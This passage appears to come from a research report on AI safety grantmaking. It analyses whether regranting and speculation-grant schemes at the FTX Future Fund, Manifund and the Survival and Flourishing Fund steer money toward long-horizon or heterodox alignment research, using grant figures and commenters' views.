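# Regranting and Speculation Grants: Does Giving Budgets to Many Individuals Fund More Long-Horizon and Unorthodox AI Alignment Research?

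## What are regranting and speculation grants?

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several individuals, who each choose grants without needing a committee's agreement. A few funders have used it since 2022 in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They have also used speculation grants, a similar method in which one person recommends a fast grant before a fund's main round and the evaluators in that round judge it afterwards. Both methods are bets that twenty or forty people deciding separately will notice and back good projects that a single office would miss or turn down.

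The bet matters most for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of that research takes many years to produce results, and some is unpopular with the people who control the large budgets. It is still unclear whether giving budgets to individuals brings such work more money.

### How a grant usually gets made

Most AI safety funders have several people review each proposal. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this process at the Alignment Project, a government-led program. The program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff judged each one on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, kept 101, and helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals,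 and 60 projects received grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller fund that closed in August 2026, applied the same idea using numerical scores. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 when LTFF explained the method. A project that one manager rated 5 and another rated 0 would average 2.5 and would not be funded.

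Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, and it finds most of its grants through its own research. A staff investigator develops a proposal with the grantee, which Open Philanthropy said typically took one to three months. After a conditional approval, the grants team checks the paperwork, and Coefficient Giving formally recommends the grant to a funding partner. This process has become much shorter. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. An older rule at Open Philanthropy also let program officers make up to 10% of their grants at their own discretion,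 with a shorter review. The difference from regranting in the number of approvals is therefore one of degree, but both approvers at Coefficient Giving work for one organisation with one set of priorities.

In a regranting program, each regrantor has a budget and can fund a project without anyone else agreeing that it is worth the money. When Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals, launched its program in 2023, its staff still committed to screening each grant for legality, legitimacy and fit with the platform's charitable mission. A regrantor can meet these requirements much more easily than they could persuade a colleague that the project is better than the alternatives.

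Speculation grants, run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), tie the individual more closely to a group. Each person with a budget, called a Speculator, never holds any money. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that represents how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions (SFF, 2025). Each grantee then enters SFF's main round, the S-Process, in which software combines several evaluators' valuations of each additional dollar to each applicant. These evaluators are called Recommenders. SFF records every speculation grant as an "impact future" and later adjusts the Speculator's budget according to how the S-Process values the grant, a step called settlement. Speculators can therefore act alone, but they have a reason to consider what the Recommenders will favor a few months later.

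### The schemes and who pays for them

Two schemes started in 2022. One was run by SFF, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has funded since 2019. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* reports that it picked about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, and gave them a combined budget of about $4 million. A later SFF forum post put the budget at about $10 million for the same number of people. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had a combined budget of about $20 million, all of it Tallinn's money.

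The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began its regranting trial in February 2022. It offered a first group of 21 people budgets, mostly from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months (FTX Future Fund, *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program*, 2022). The fund collapsed with the exchange that November, but it had already judged regranting a very promising way to find new people and projects.

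Manifund cited that verdict when it began its own program the following year. Its first cohort had 14 regrantors with $50,000 to $400,000 each, and $1.5 million of the money came from one anonymous donor. The program has run every year since. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Outside donors fund the budgets, and Manifund asks them for a further 5% towards its running costs. For 2026, Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes a new option for people with at least $50,000 of their own. They use Manifund's paperwork and network, but this is regranting only in a loose sense because nobody has delegated anything to them.

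Lightcone Commons followed in July 2026. Oliver Habryka, who had co-designed the speculation grant process, built it mainly as a shared round in which funders choose which evaluators to trust and split the cost of projects that several funders want. Funders can also invite "direct grantors", who can fund a project immediately on their own. If the next round allocates money to that project, the first dollars go back into the grantor's budget. The launch post listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other funders matched it, about $5 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and smaller sums from two funds and several individuals. By November 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the expected total for the first round had grown to about $45 million. No published figure shows how much of that will pass through direct grantors.

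These schemes have added many more people who decide on grants than donors, and the same donors keep appearing. Tallinn finances the Speculators and was the largest named backer of Lightcone Commons at its launch. Moskovitz joined him in funding SFF's 2026 main round and, with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money.

### Long-horizon and heterodox agendas

A long-horizon agenda is a research program that its backers expect to pay off only after several years. A heterodox agenda is one that the main funders and laboratories mostly do not favour at the time of the grant. People tend to conflate the two because slow theoretical work is often also unfashionable, but a project can easily be one without the other.

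The standard example of long-horizon work is the mathematical theory of agents. Researchers at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), one of the groups in SFF's 2025 round (SFF, 2025), try to prove general results about systems that learn and pursue goals, so that guarantees might cover systems nobody has built yet. LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a "Scientist AI" that proposes and checks hypotheses with as little tendency to act on its own as possible. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope it could let developers predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

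LawZero and the Stanford pair both hold grants from the Alignment Project, whose partners, according to UK AISI, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The two grantees' research may well take years, but it doesn't seem unorthodox.

The clearest examples of funding for unorthodox work come from Manifund's regrantors, whose grants appear in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Three of them gave $80,000 to a project on acausal interactions, which studies how an AI system should treat other agents it can reason about but cannot communicate with. One regrantor, Thomas Larsen, gave $40,000 to "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models", an attempt to build a model of the world that people can read and use without an AI agent attached to it. Both projects are probably long-horizon too.

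A third grant covered only five weeks of work. In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for Rob Long's research on whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. Few people in AI safety were funding such work then. Long later founded Eleos AI, which Manifund reports has since raised more than $2 million from established funders.

The definition of heterodox includes a date because, as that history shows, large funders change their views, sometimes quickly. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant in 2026, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Its support for Tsimerman's institute is meant to draw leading mathematicians into the field. The field's biggest funder now supports some ambitious theory, so a regrantor who backs similar work in 2026 is taking a less unusual position than one who did so in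 2022.

### Finding, approving and additional money

A regrantor can add to what a large funder does in two ways, by finding projects the funder had not seen and by approving projects the funder would have declined.

The FTX Future Fund described the aim of its regranting almost entirely as finding grants that its own staff were likely to miss. Manifund (2025) also wants regrantors to fund projects that a larger funder has seen but not funded. It prefers "local" grants, made within a regrantor's own network and unknown to Open Philanthropy, but it adds that Open Philanthropy sometimes cannot fund an opportunity it has seen, for instance because of the risk to its reputation, and is sometimes wrong about a proposal's value. One of Manifund's 2025 regrantors, Aidan O'Gara, already made grants at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, so he was unlikely to need help finding projects.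 Manifund says its budget let him make grants that Longview might not want to endorse in public, as well as small grants, since Longview rarely considers anything under $200,000.

The two functions help different projects. An unknown graduate student with a conventional five-year plan needs someone to find her, which a large funder could also do by hiring scouts. Scouts can't help a well-known researcher whose agenda the large funders have read and rejected, because he needs someone to approve it. Heterodox work, by definition, runs into this second problem more often.

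Neither function increases funding unless the money is additional, meaning that the project would not have received it without the scheme. Suppose a regrantor gives $50,000 to a laboratory just before Coefficient Giving was going to give it the same amount, and Coefficient Giving then decides not to. The laboratory is no better off, and Coefficient Giving has $50,000 to spend on its next choice, which may be nothing like the work the regrantor wanted to support. A table of regrants would still show $50,000 for that laboratory. Manifund says that neither it nor its donors are keen to replace Open Philanthropy's dollars in this way. Its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, after Open Philanthropy and SFF had given $2 million, and Manifund ranks the grant as less exciting for that reason.

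We can roughly estimate this for speculation grants because SFF deducts the early grant from the later one. If a group receives Y dollars from a Speculator and the main round recommends a total of Z, SFF then pays max(0, Z − Y), so the group ends up with the larger of Y and Z. CORAL had a $50,000 speculation grant in 2025 and a recommended total of $140,000. If the Recommenders would have valued it the same without the early grant, that grant got CORAL some of the money sooner but didn't increase the total. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a $235,000 speculation grant and a recommended total of $85,000, so it received $150,000 more than the round would have given it.

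Across all the organisations recommended in 2025, SFF puts this excess at $0.59 million, while those organisations had already received about $6.7 million in speculation grants. By that measure, about 9% of the early money was additional. The true share is probably higher, because the excess leaves out speculation grants to applicants for whom the round then recommended nothing. A speculation grant also guarantees an applicant's eligibility for the main round, so in some cases one Speculator's approval may have made the larger sum possible.

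### How much money is involved

| Funder and type of grant | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund, all regranting | 2023 to mid-2026 | $5.1 million |
| SFF, 2025 round including speculation grants | 2025 | $34.9 million |
| SFF, 2026 main round | 2026 | $63.6 million |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, same areas | 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion |

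The figures are not perfectly comparable, but the differences don't change the picture much. SFF's list includes work on biosecurity and on feeding people after disasters, and Manifund's regrantors have occasionally funded projects on organ donation or animal welfare. Manifund also gives a higher figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025, $409 million, because it adds up two broader funds. Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants averaging about $15,000. Together, these come to roughly a seventh of SFF's 2025 total and 1.5% of Coefficient Giving's. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to these areas, about 70 times what Manifund's regrantors have ever given.

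So even if all of those regrants had gone to slow or unpopular research, the direct effect on the field's overall spending would be hard to see. Regrants can still be decisive in a small enough area. The acausal research project had raised $80,000 on Manifund by mid-2026, all of it from regrantors.

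## What did the first large trial of regranting show?

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund's regrantors gave away about $31 million in under four months, roughly six times what Manifund's regrantors have given in three years. Most of what outsiders know about the trial comes from Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. The fund's own staff wrote it while the trial was still running, so it is a funder's early assessment of its own program, though a fairly frank one.

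### How the program worked

The fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX. According to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* (2022), the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and possibly $1 billion. Its handful of staff could not investigate enough grants themselves to give away that much. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022) that the team relied heavily on regrantors and on more than a dozen outside advisers.

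In early April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It also signed up more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could submit proposals on a short form. Staff gave their recommendations some deference. Staff also partly randomised who took part in which version. They set aside over $100 million for the whole experiment, which would run until the autumn.

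Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, talk to the grantees and vouch for the quality of the work. Staff then screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and from which the fund drew many of its contacts. Staff usually answered within 72 hours. According to Beckstead, a second staff member also endorsed a typical grant before someone else gave the final sign-off, but for regrants these checks were mainly about avoiding harm. Reviewers might suggest improvements, but the regrantor could ignore them.

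The fund's speed mattered for Braden Leach, a law student who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor who had read the paper offered to fund him to work on biosecurity, but Leach also had an offer from a law firm and little time to decide. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he took it.

The FTX Future Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. Staff gave more money to regrantors whose early grants they liked. The fund also warned that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported.

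These rules had opposite effects on slow or unpopular research. The warning about established organisations encouraged regrantors to fund people nobody else was paying. The bonus favoured projects that suited the staff's own taste, since a regrantor earned more by starting projects that the staff would soon want to fund themselves. A mathematician's long research program might not have results in time to earn the bonus, and an agenda that the staff thought misguided would probably never earn it.

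### The results in June 2022

By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments. The update reports them alongside the fund's two other channels, which were an open call for applications and grants that staff found themselves.

| Channel | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
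| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Regrantors handled less than a quarter of the fund's money but over half of what it spent on AI. Their priorities differed from the staff's, although one grant accounts for much of the difference. Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit, received $5 million, while the other 59 AI regrants totaled about $6 million.

The money was just as unevenly distributed across the program as a whole. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million, while 110 grants of less than $50,000 came to about $2 million. Many of these smaller grants supported students and people changing careers. Over half of the more than 100 regrantors had made no grant at all, while a few had spent their whole budget and received another. Together, the regrantors had used under a third of the money available, so a shortage of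 funds wasn't holding them back.

Beckstead and colleagues favoured regranting partly because it took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Regrants were also smaller, averaging about $185,000 against $390,000, so each took less than a quarter of the staff time of an open-call grant. Part of this saving came from paying regrantors to do work that staff would otherwise have done. In the comments on the update, Dominik Peters asked whether the fund's figures on the value of its time counted the regrantors' hours. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be difficult either way, since an open call takes more of applicants' time.

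### Finding and approving

Staff thought they would not have known about most of the regrants by default. They also thought about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. These judgments suggest that the program helped much more by finding grants staff would have missed than by approving grants they would have turned down.

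The evidence that regrantors found new people is weaker than it looks, because the first judgment seems to be a share of grants and the second is a share of dollars. About two thirds of the regrants were under $50,000, so the grants that staff would have missed, though a majority, could all be small and add up to well under a tenth of the money. The update doesn't include how many of the eleven largest grants were new to the staff. If staff already knew about most of those, the regrantors found many new people but sent them little of the money.

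The 80% figure implies that at most a fifth of the money, roughly $6 million, went to grants that the staff would have declined if they had judged the projects themselves. The true amount is probably lower, since that fifth also includes grants they were unsure about. The fifth covers every cause the fund supported, from forecasting to immigration policy. If AI's share of it matched AI's share of all regrants, about $2 million went to AI projects solely on a regrantor's judgment.

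The ceiling of one fifth covers only the grants that passed the screen, and a regrantor who expected a refusal had little reason to submit anything, so we can't infer from it that regrantors mostly agreed with the staff. It is hard to know how much the screen removed, but one participant published his record. Greg Colbourn, a recommender without his own budget, wrote in the discussion under Deogin (2022), *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*, that the fund had approved 11 of his 21 recommendations but only 32% of their value. The rejected recommendations were therefore more than twice as large, on average, as the approved ones. Colbourn believed that people with their own budgets faced a lower bar.

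Colbourn was arguing with Neel Nanda, who had objected to the claim that very few people controlled the Future Fund's money, given the size of the regranting program. He answered that the fund could veto any regrant, so regrantors had influence but not control. Charlie Guthmann added that a regrantor who once contacted him had seemed stressed and appeared to be choosing whatever the team was most likely to accept. This is one person's impression of one conversation, but the fund's pay rules would also lead one to expect this behavior. The veto matters a great deal for heterodox research, because a regrantor who has to guess what the staff will accept can still bring them projects but has much less room to overrule their judgment.

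### What reached alignment theory

In late July 2022, the fund's public list of regrants had 46 entries worth about $14.5 million. One of them, for $200,000, was clearly for long-horizon alignment theory. It funded a mathematics researcher to spend between one and a half and three years at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), working with Vanessa Kosoy on the learning-theoretic agenda, which is mathematical work of the same kind as CORAL's. Few regrants to individuals lasted nearly as long, so this is a good example of what supporters of regranting hope for. But it amounts to under 2% of the regrantors' AI money, and the Future Fund also gave ALTER $320,000 outside the regranting program, so the fund's staff also knew about the organisation.

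Most of the other AI entries were for work that machine learning researchers would have found familiar. Regrantors paid for a competition on detecting hidden flaws in neural networks, prizes for papers on robustness, a contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse, and a summer course for up to 100 students. The grant to Ought supported the less common idea of supervising an AI system by checking the steps of its work as well as the result. Another regrant gave $272,000 to a team building a quantitative model of how AI could become dangerous. Funders do not seem to have been avoiding either project.

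The evidence shows one clear case of theoretical work, but there may be others. A few regrants on the list paid individuals for several months of "research on AI safety" without naming a topic. The list also omits nearly three quarters of the regrants made by mid-June, which account for more than half of the money and include at least six of the eleven largest grants.

The open call brought alignment theory much more money. The fund advertised it for three weeks, received over 1,700 applications and supported 4% of them. It gave Cornell $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine, his students and his collaborators to work on alignment theory. Beckstead and colleagues singled this out as an alignment project that they might not otherwise have considered. The grant was more than seven times the size of the ALTER regrant, and it came through ordinary central review. According to Beckstead,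 two people read every application, and two or more experts in the field read most of those that the fund supported.

A single grant can't show that open calls are better for theory in general. The staff were disappointed with this open call overall. It took about twice as long as they had hoped, and most of the applicants they liked were already in their areas of interest or in effective altruism. A commenter, Locke_USA, pointed out that three weeks is very little time for someone outside the movement with a full-time job to develop a fundable idea. Even so, Levine's grant is some evidence against the argument that funders need regrantors to discover unusual researchers, since he applied and the reviewers approved him.

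### Secrecy, favouritism and harmful grants

The fund did not publish the names of its regrantors. When quinn, a reader of the June update, asked for a list sorted by subject, Jeff Kaufman guessed that applicants would overwhelm anyone on it. He added that regranting was meant to use people's local knowledge, not to give strangers more grantmakers to approach. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game and help people with harmful projects look for the one regrantor willing to fund them. A commenter called Gavin worried that regrantors on a public list could no longer trust that new acquaintances were not after money.

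Gavin also said that secrecy reduced accountability and left more room for nepotism. He judged these risks smaller, but noted that the open call had given people without connections another way to seek funding. The fund had just said that it would not repeat the call for at least a couple of months, which left very few options for an unorthodox researcher who knew none of the regrantors. Gavin suggested that regrantors could publish anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached. Manifund later named its regrantors and published their reasons.

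Secrecy also made criticism harder. In May 2022, Peter Wildeford commented on Beckstead's post that people could hardly criticise the fund's grants when it had not disclosed many of them. Bankman-Fried replied that he totally agreed. The public lists published that summer answered only part of the complaint, because they left out some regrants.

The fund allowed regrantors to support people they knew. One individual donor told the fund that a ban on this would have blocked several of his own most promising grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a staff member, replied that a wide network was part of what made a good regrantor, but that regrantors had to disclose conflicts of interest and the fund might refuse a grant because of them. Beckstead presented the random element in selection as another safeguard against favouritism, meant to make the process fairer and to make being left out matter less.

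Neither measure deals with a subtler favouritism, in which the people a funder trusts already think as it does. *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022) praised the program as a valuable experiment, but expressed unease that the fund's way of choosing regrantors might repeat the biases of existing grantmakers. The June results seem to me to support this objection more than any other. If staff would have been happy with 80% of the spending anyway, then either the regrantors shared their judgment or the screen and the pay brought the regrantors' choices into line with it. Beckstead and colleagues welcomed the wider range of viewpoints that regrantors brought, but did not measure it.

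When 100 people make grants separately, one of them may fund a harmful project that everyone else would rightly refuse. The fund screened proposals to guard against this. Staff reported seeing few proposals that looked harmful, and fewer wasteful grants than they had expected. They also admitted that they might have rejected some worthwhile projects out of caution, because they were unsure of the risks. That caution probably counts against unfamiliar research more than against a summer school or a prize.

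### What the collapse left unmeasured

Staff planned to review the program systematically in October 2022 and estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants, but FTX failed in November, before they had published any such review. The team resigned and, in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), apologised to grantees it could no longer support. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* recounts that Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. More than 100 people had helped choose the grants, but they all lost their budgets at once because the money came from one fortune.

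The randomisation was probably the greatest scientific loss. In July 2022, Parker Whitfill had suggested treating it like the random assignment of judges to court cases, where economists use differences in outcomes to measure the judge's effect. The fund could have tested whether particular kinds of grantmaker made better grants. It could also have compared regrantors with recommenders, which would have come close to measuring the effect of giving people a budget rather than only asking for their advice. Either test required someone to assess the projects several years later, including those the fund had rejected. In January 2023, Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic of how effective altruism distributes power, wrote in the comments on joshcmorrison (2023), *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?*, that she had been glad to see the regranting but that, as far as she knew, the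 fund had collected no data on how well it worked.

The collapse also ended the fund's most practical test of quality, which was whether its own staff would choose to support a regrantor's projects again. That test would have shown little about long-horizon research by October anyway. The mathematician at ALTER, for example, had funding for up to three years, but the review was due after about six months.

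## How does a Manifund regrantor choose and make a grant?

Manifund's regrantors are unpaid, unlike the FTX Future Fund's. They therefore lose no income by backing a project the staff dislike, although everyone can see who backed it and why. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, said in the comments on its 2023 launch post that he suspected the Future Fund's pay scheme created bad incentives.

### From the first conversation to the payment

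The largest regrant of Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, went to Forethought, a group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, started the process by asking Forethought to apply. Manifund encourages regrantors to invite applications, and suggests that they ask friends for leads, run a prize or publish a request for proposals. Applicants can also post a proposal on the website without knowing anyone, and any regrantor or member of the public can put money towards it.

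The regrantor then settles on an amount and writes a public explanation. Nanda gave $200,000 and wrote that he mainly valued Forethought's high-level strategic thinking. Manifund's staff then screen the grant and can veto it for any reason, though Manifund expects to defer to the regrantor often. Once they approve it, the grantee can withdraw the money from their account on the site. In 2023 Manifund expected grantees to reach this point less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025 it could get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation if the grantee was in a hurry.

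Other regrantors can add money. In the same month, Ethan Perez of Anthropic gave Forethought $100,000 and three more regrantors gave $65,000 between them, which brought the total to $365,000.

In the first week after the program launched, regrantors committed about $70,000 across six grants, less than Manifund had hoped. Manifund blamed busy regrantors, the time it takes to write explanations, and "funder chicken", in which each regrantor waits for someone else to pay. Chen later recalled the same problem with Apollo Research and with Timaeus, a new group studying how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but it wasn't clear whose budget should cover them. Unpopular projects probably suffer less from this, since a lone supporter knows that nobody else will fund them.

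### Who gets a budget

Donors and Manifund's staff both choose regrantors. In 2023 the anonymous donor who gave most of the money nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and staff chose those with $50,000 budgets. Large donors can still nominate regrantors or add to the budgets of people they trust. People can also apply. Fifteen did in the first week, and Manifund quickly took on two of them, Renan Araujo and Joel Becker. Araujo had contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America. Becker knew many people in effective altruism and was the most profitable forecaster on Manifold, the prediction market Chen had helped found.

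For 2025, Manifund announced ten regrantors with at least $100,000 each. The amounts below are rounded totals of the grants Manifund lists for that cycle.

| Regrantor | Employer when announced | Given in the 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $450,000 |
| Joel Becker | METR | $350,000 |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | $170,000 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent | $120,000 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | $100,000 |
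| Lauren Mangla | Constellation | $100,000 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | $80,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force | None listed |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview Philanthropy | None listed |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | None listed |

Most of the rest came from five other people. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training program MATS, gave about $220,000, and Perez gave $110,000. Alexandra Bates, Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, each gave between $90,000 and $100,000.

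Nanda, Becker and Kidd thus decided where about half of the money went. Nanda and Perez, the two who worked at leading AI laboratories, directed 28%. Including Becker, who has since joined Anthropic, raises the share to about 46%. People who work at laboratories can fund more than what laboratories want, and Nanda's biggest grant went to a group that does broad strategic research. Still, the program was meant to spread funding decisions beyond the main institutions, and people inside those institutions have made many of those decisions.

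Manifund's stated criteria for regrantors in 2025 were good taste in people and projects, at least five hours a month to spend on regranting, and knowledge of places or subjects that other funders cover poorly. It also preferred people without easy access to other funding, so it mostly avoided existing grantmakers. O'Gara was an exception, but he does not appear among the people who made grants that cycle.

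For 2026, Manifund is looking for "taste, dealflow, and hustle" in regrantors. Investors use "deal flow" to mean a steady supply of opportunities, and hustle is roughly the energy to pursue them. Manifund has also become more interested in professional grantmakers, and wants to invite some from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Swiss funder Macroscopic, because even they come across projects that are too small, too weird or off-topic for their day jobs.

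Several 2025 regrantors had worked for organisations that earlier regrantors funded, including Hobbhahn at Apollo and Besiroglu at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Manifund compares this to prediction markets, where people who forecast well have more to bet next time. The comparison seems to fit long-horizon research less well, because a forecaster finds out within months whether a bet was right, but someone who backed a ten-year theoretical program in 2023 still can't show that it was a good choice. Meanwhile, the budgets go to people whose picks succeeded quickly.

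Gideon, a commenter on the launch post, thought the first regrantors were too alike to do much exploring. He wanted regrantors from more countries and academic backgrounds, and perhaps one who doubted longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority. A regrantor in Latin America replied that living there had basically no effect on their own choices. Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's first engineer, agreed that the group relied too heavily on the San Francisco Bay Area. Chen said he would love to find Republican regrantors or ones without a degree.

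### How separate are the decisions?

Each regrantor can act alone, but most see what the others are doing. They read one another's public comments, talk in a shared chat group and sometimes meet for dinner. When Timaeus first asked for money, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had mentored its founder, contributed and endorsed it. According to Manifund, his support led Weinberg and Kidd to contribute too.

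Chen wrote in 2025 that most regrants had only one regrantor funding them. But in the next cycle, well over half of the money went to projects funded by at least two. That share overstates how much regrantors agreed, because some of the second contributions were token amounts. For example, Leech gave $97,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, and Chen added $3,000.

Regrantors also rely on the judgment of people without budgets. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had influenced his view of it "extremely heavily". Before funding the acausal research project, Larsen asked several people he trusted in that area and heard only praise. Regrantors with a few hours a month to spare can hardly avoid relying on others. Larsen's grant shows that an agenda can pass this kind of check if a few respected people take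 it seriously, but an agenda without such support will probably fail, whether one person or a committee does the checking.

The same people also review grants for other schemes. Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch were the initial reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a separate $1 million round that Manifund helped to administer in 2026. The number of schemes therefore overstates how many independent judges the field has.

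### Conflicts of interest

The first dispute about favouritism began when an anonymous commenter on the launch post objected that Weinberg had a $50,000 budget, little work experience and a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that they had just married, that a board of advisers had approved hiring her, and that they both had budgets so that they could test their own software. Weinberg conceded that it looked bad and that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker elsewhere, but she thought her grants were better than leaving the money in a bank account. She later helped fund Timaeus, which Manifund now counts as its best regrant. That is evidence that the grant was a good choice, but weaker evidence that she is good at finding projects, because she was following Hubinger.

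Manifund lets regrantors fund projects they advise or otherwise work on, but it checks those grants more strictly and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. Otherwise, it relies mostly on regrantors to disclose conflicts of interest. When Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, she mentioned that she now worked at the AI Futures Project, which had been collaborating with Lightcone. Larsen, who also worked at the AI Futures Project, gave Lightcone $10,000 and disclosed his conflict too.

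Both also said that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. A strict rule against conflicts of interest would have blocked these grants. Unpopular fields are small, and the people who understand a project well enough to defend it have often worked with the people running it.

### Becker's first budget

Joel Becker had run a selective fellowship before he became a regrantor, and he expected his large professional network to be his advantage, but it didn't matter much. He made eight grants totalling $51,000 from his 2023 budget. Only one came from asking his contacts for recommendations, a $10,000 grant to GAP, an organisation run by Greg Sadler. The grant to Rob Long for research on AI consciousness came from private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway.

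Becker had a few guesses about the reason. He suspected that leads come from talking to people in person, and he had spent an unusually isolated year. His contacts weren't used to looking for things to fund. They also had no reason to tell him about a great person who should start a great organisation, because that would cost far more than a share of $50,000. The last problem applies to any regrantor with a small budget.

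Even so, other funders seemed unlikely to make most of his grants. Long and two other researchers asked for funding only because of Becker, and received about $10,000 in total. Another $38,000 went to four projects that he thought were hard for charities to support or that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on. These were GAP, an initiative called ALERT, Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. So about three quarters of Becker's budget went to projects he approved but did not find, and about a fifth to projects he found. The Future Fund's staff had believed that their regrantors mostly found projects. Eight grants are a very small sample, and the classification is Becker's own, but they show a regrantor using his independence to fund things that institutions avoided.

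None of the eight was theoretical alignment research. Becker decided in advance to be wary of any grant that required comparing the merits of AI safety agendas, because he lacked the expertise. He also held back when he expected others to fund a project, and passed over some projects that excited him because other funders could evaluate them more easily. Those projects all got funding from grantmakers who knew the subject better. This was sensible, but it left the choice between agendas to the specialists whom regranting might have bypassed.

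### Funding people instead of projects

Manifund similarly advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects." It borrows the rule from start-up investing, where investors are usually told to judge the founders more than the idea.

The rule can help an unorthodox agenda, because a regrantor who trusts a researcher can pay for six months of work without agreeing with it, even if it will probably fail. Timaeus benefited in this way. Few people had tried applying its branch of mathematics, singular learning theory, to alignment, but Hubinger knew from mentoring Jesse Hoogland that he was worth backing.

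Evidence about people favours those who work on popular agendas. Suppose two researchers are equally able, but one works on a popular topic and the other on something most of the field considers a dead end. The first will find it easier to get co-authors, references and a job at a known organisation. A regrantor who compares only the two people will prefer the first, and so follow the field's taste without considering the agendas. The regrantor will also fail to notice when an agenda is neglected, which may be the best reason to fund it.

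The rule therefore seems to help unorthodox work mainly when a regrantor already respects the person doing it. Leo Gao's microgrants, which Manifund helped to run, start from the idea rather than the person. Gao asked for unusual, ambitious proposals that others might hesitate to fund, and by mid-2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000.

### Three regrants that fitted less well

In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson picked three grants that he thought had not made good use of the program. He had recently joined Manifund's staff and described his views as low-confidence. Chen added that the grants were not necessarily bad, but that another funder or a direct donation could have funded the work just as well.

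Leopold Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to Epoch AI for a pilot of a new benchmark. Richardson disliked how little detail was public, though confidentiality required this, and worried that the benchmark might help developers make AI more capable. Epoch had also received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Aschenbrenner had pointed out that none of Epoch's other funding was for this project, but Richardson wondered whether that meant Epoch and its funders valued it less. Regrantors who habitually reasoned this way would fund very little unorthodox work, since such work is unorthodox partly because other people refuse to fund it.

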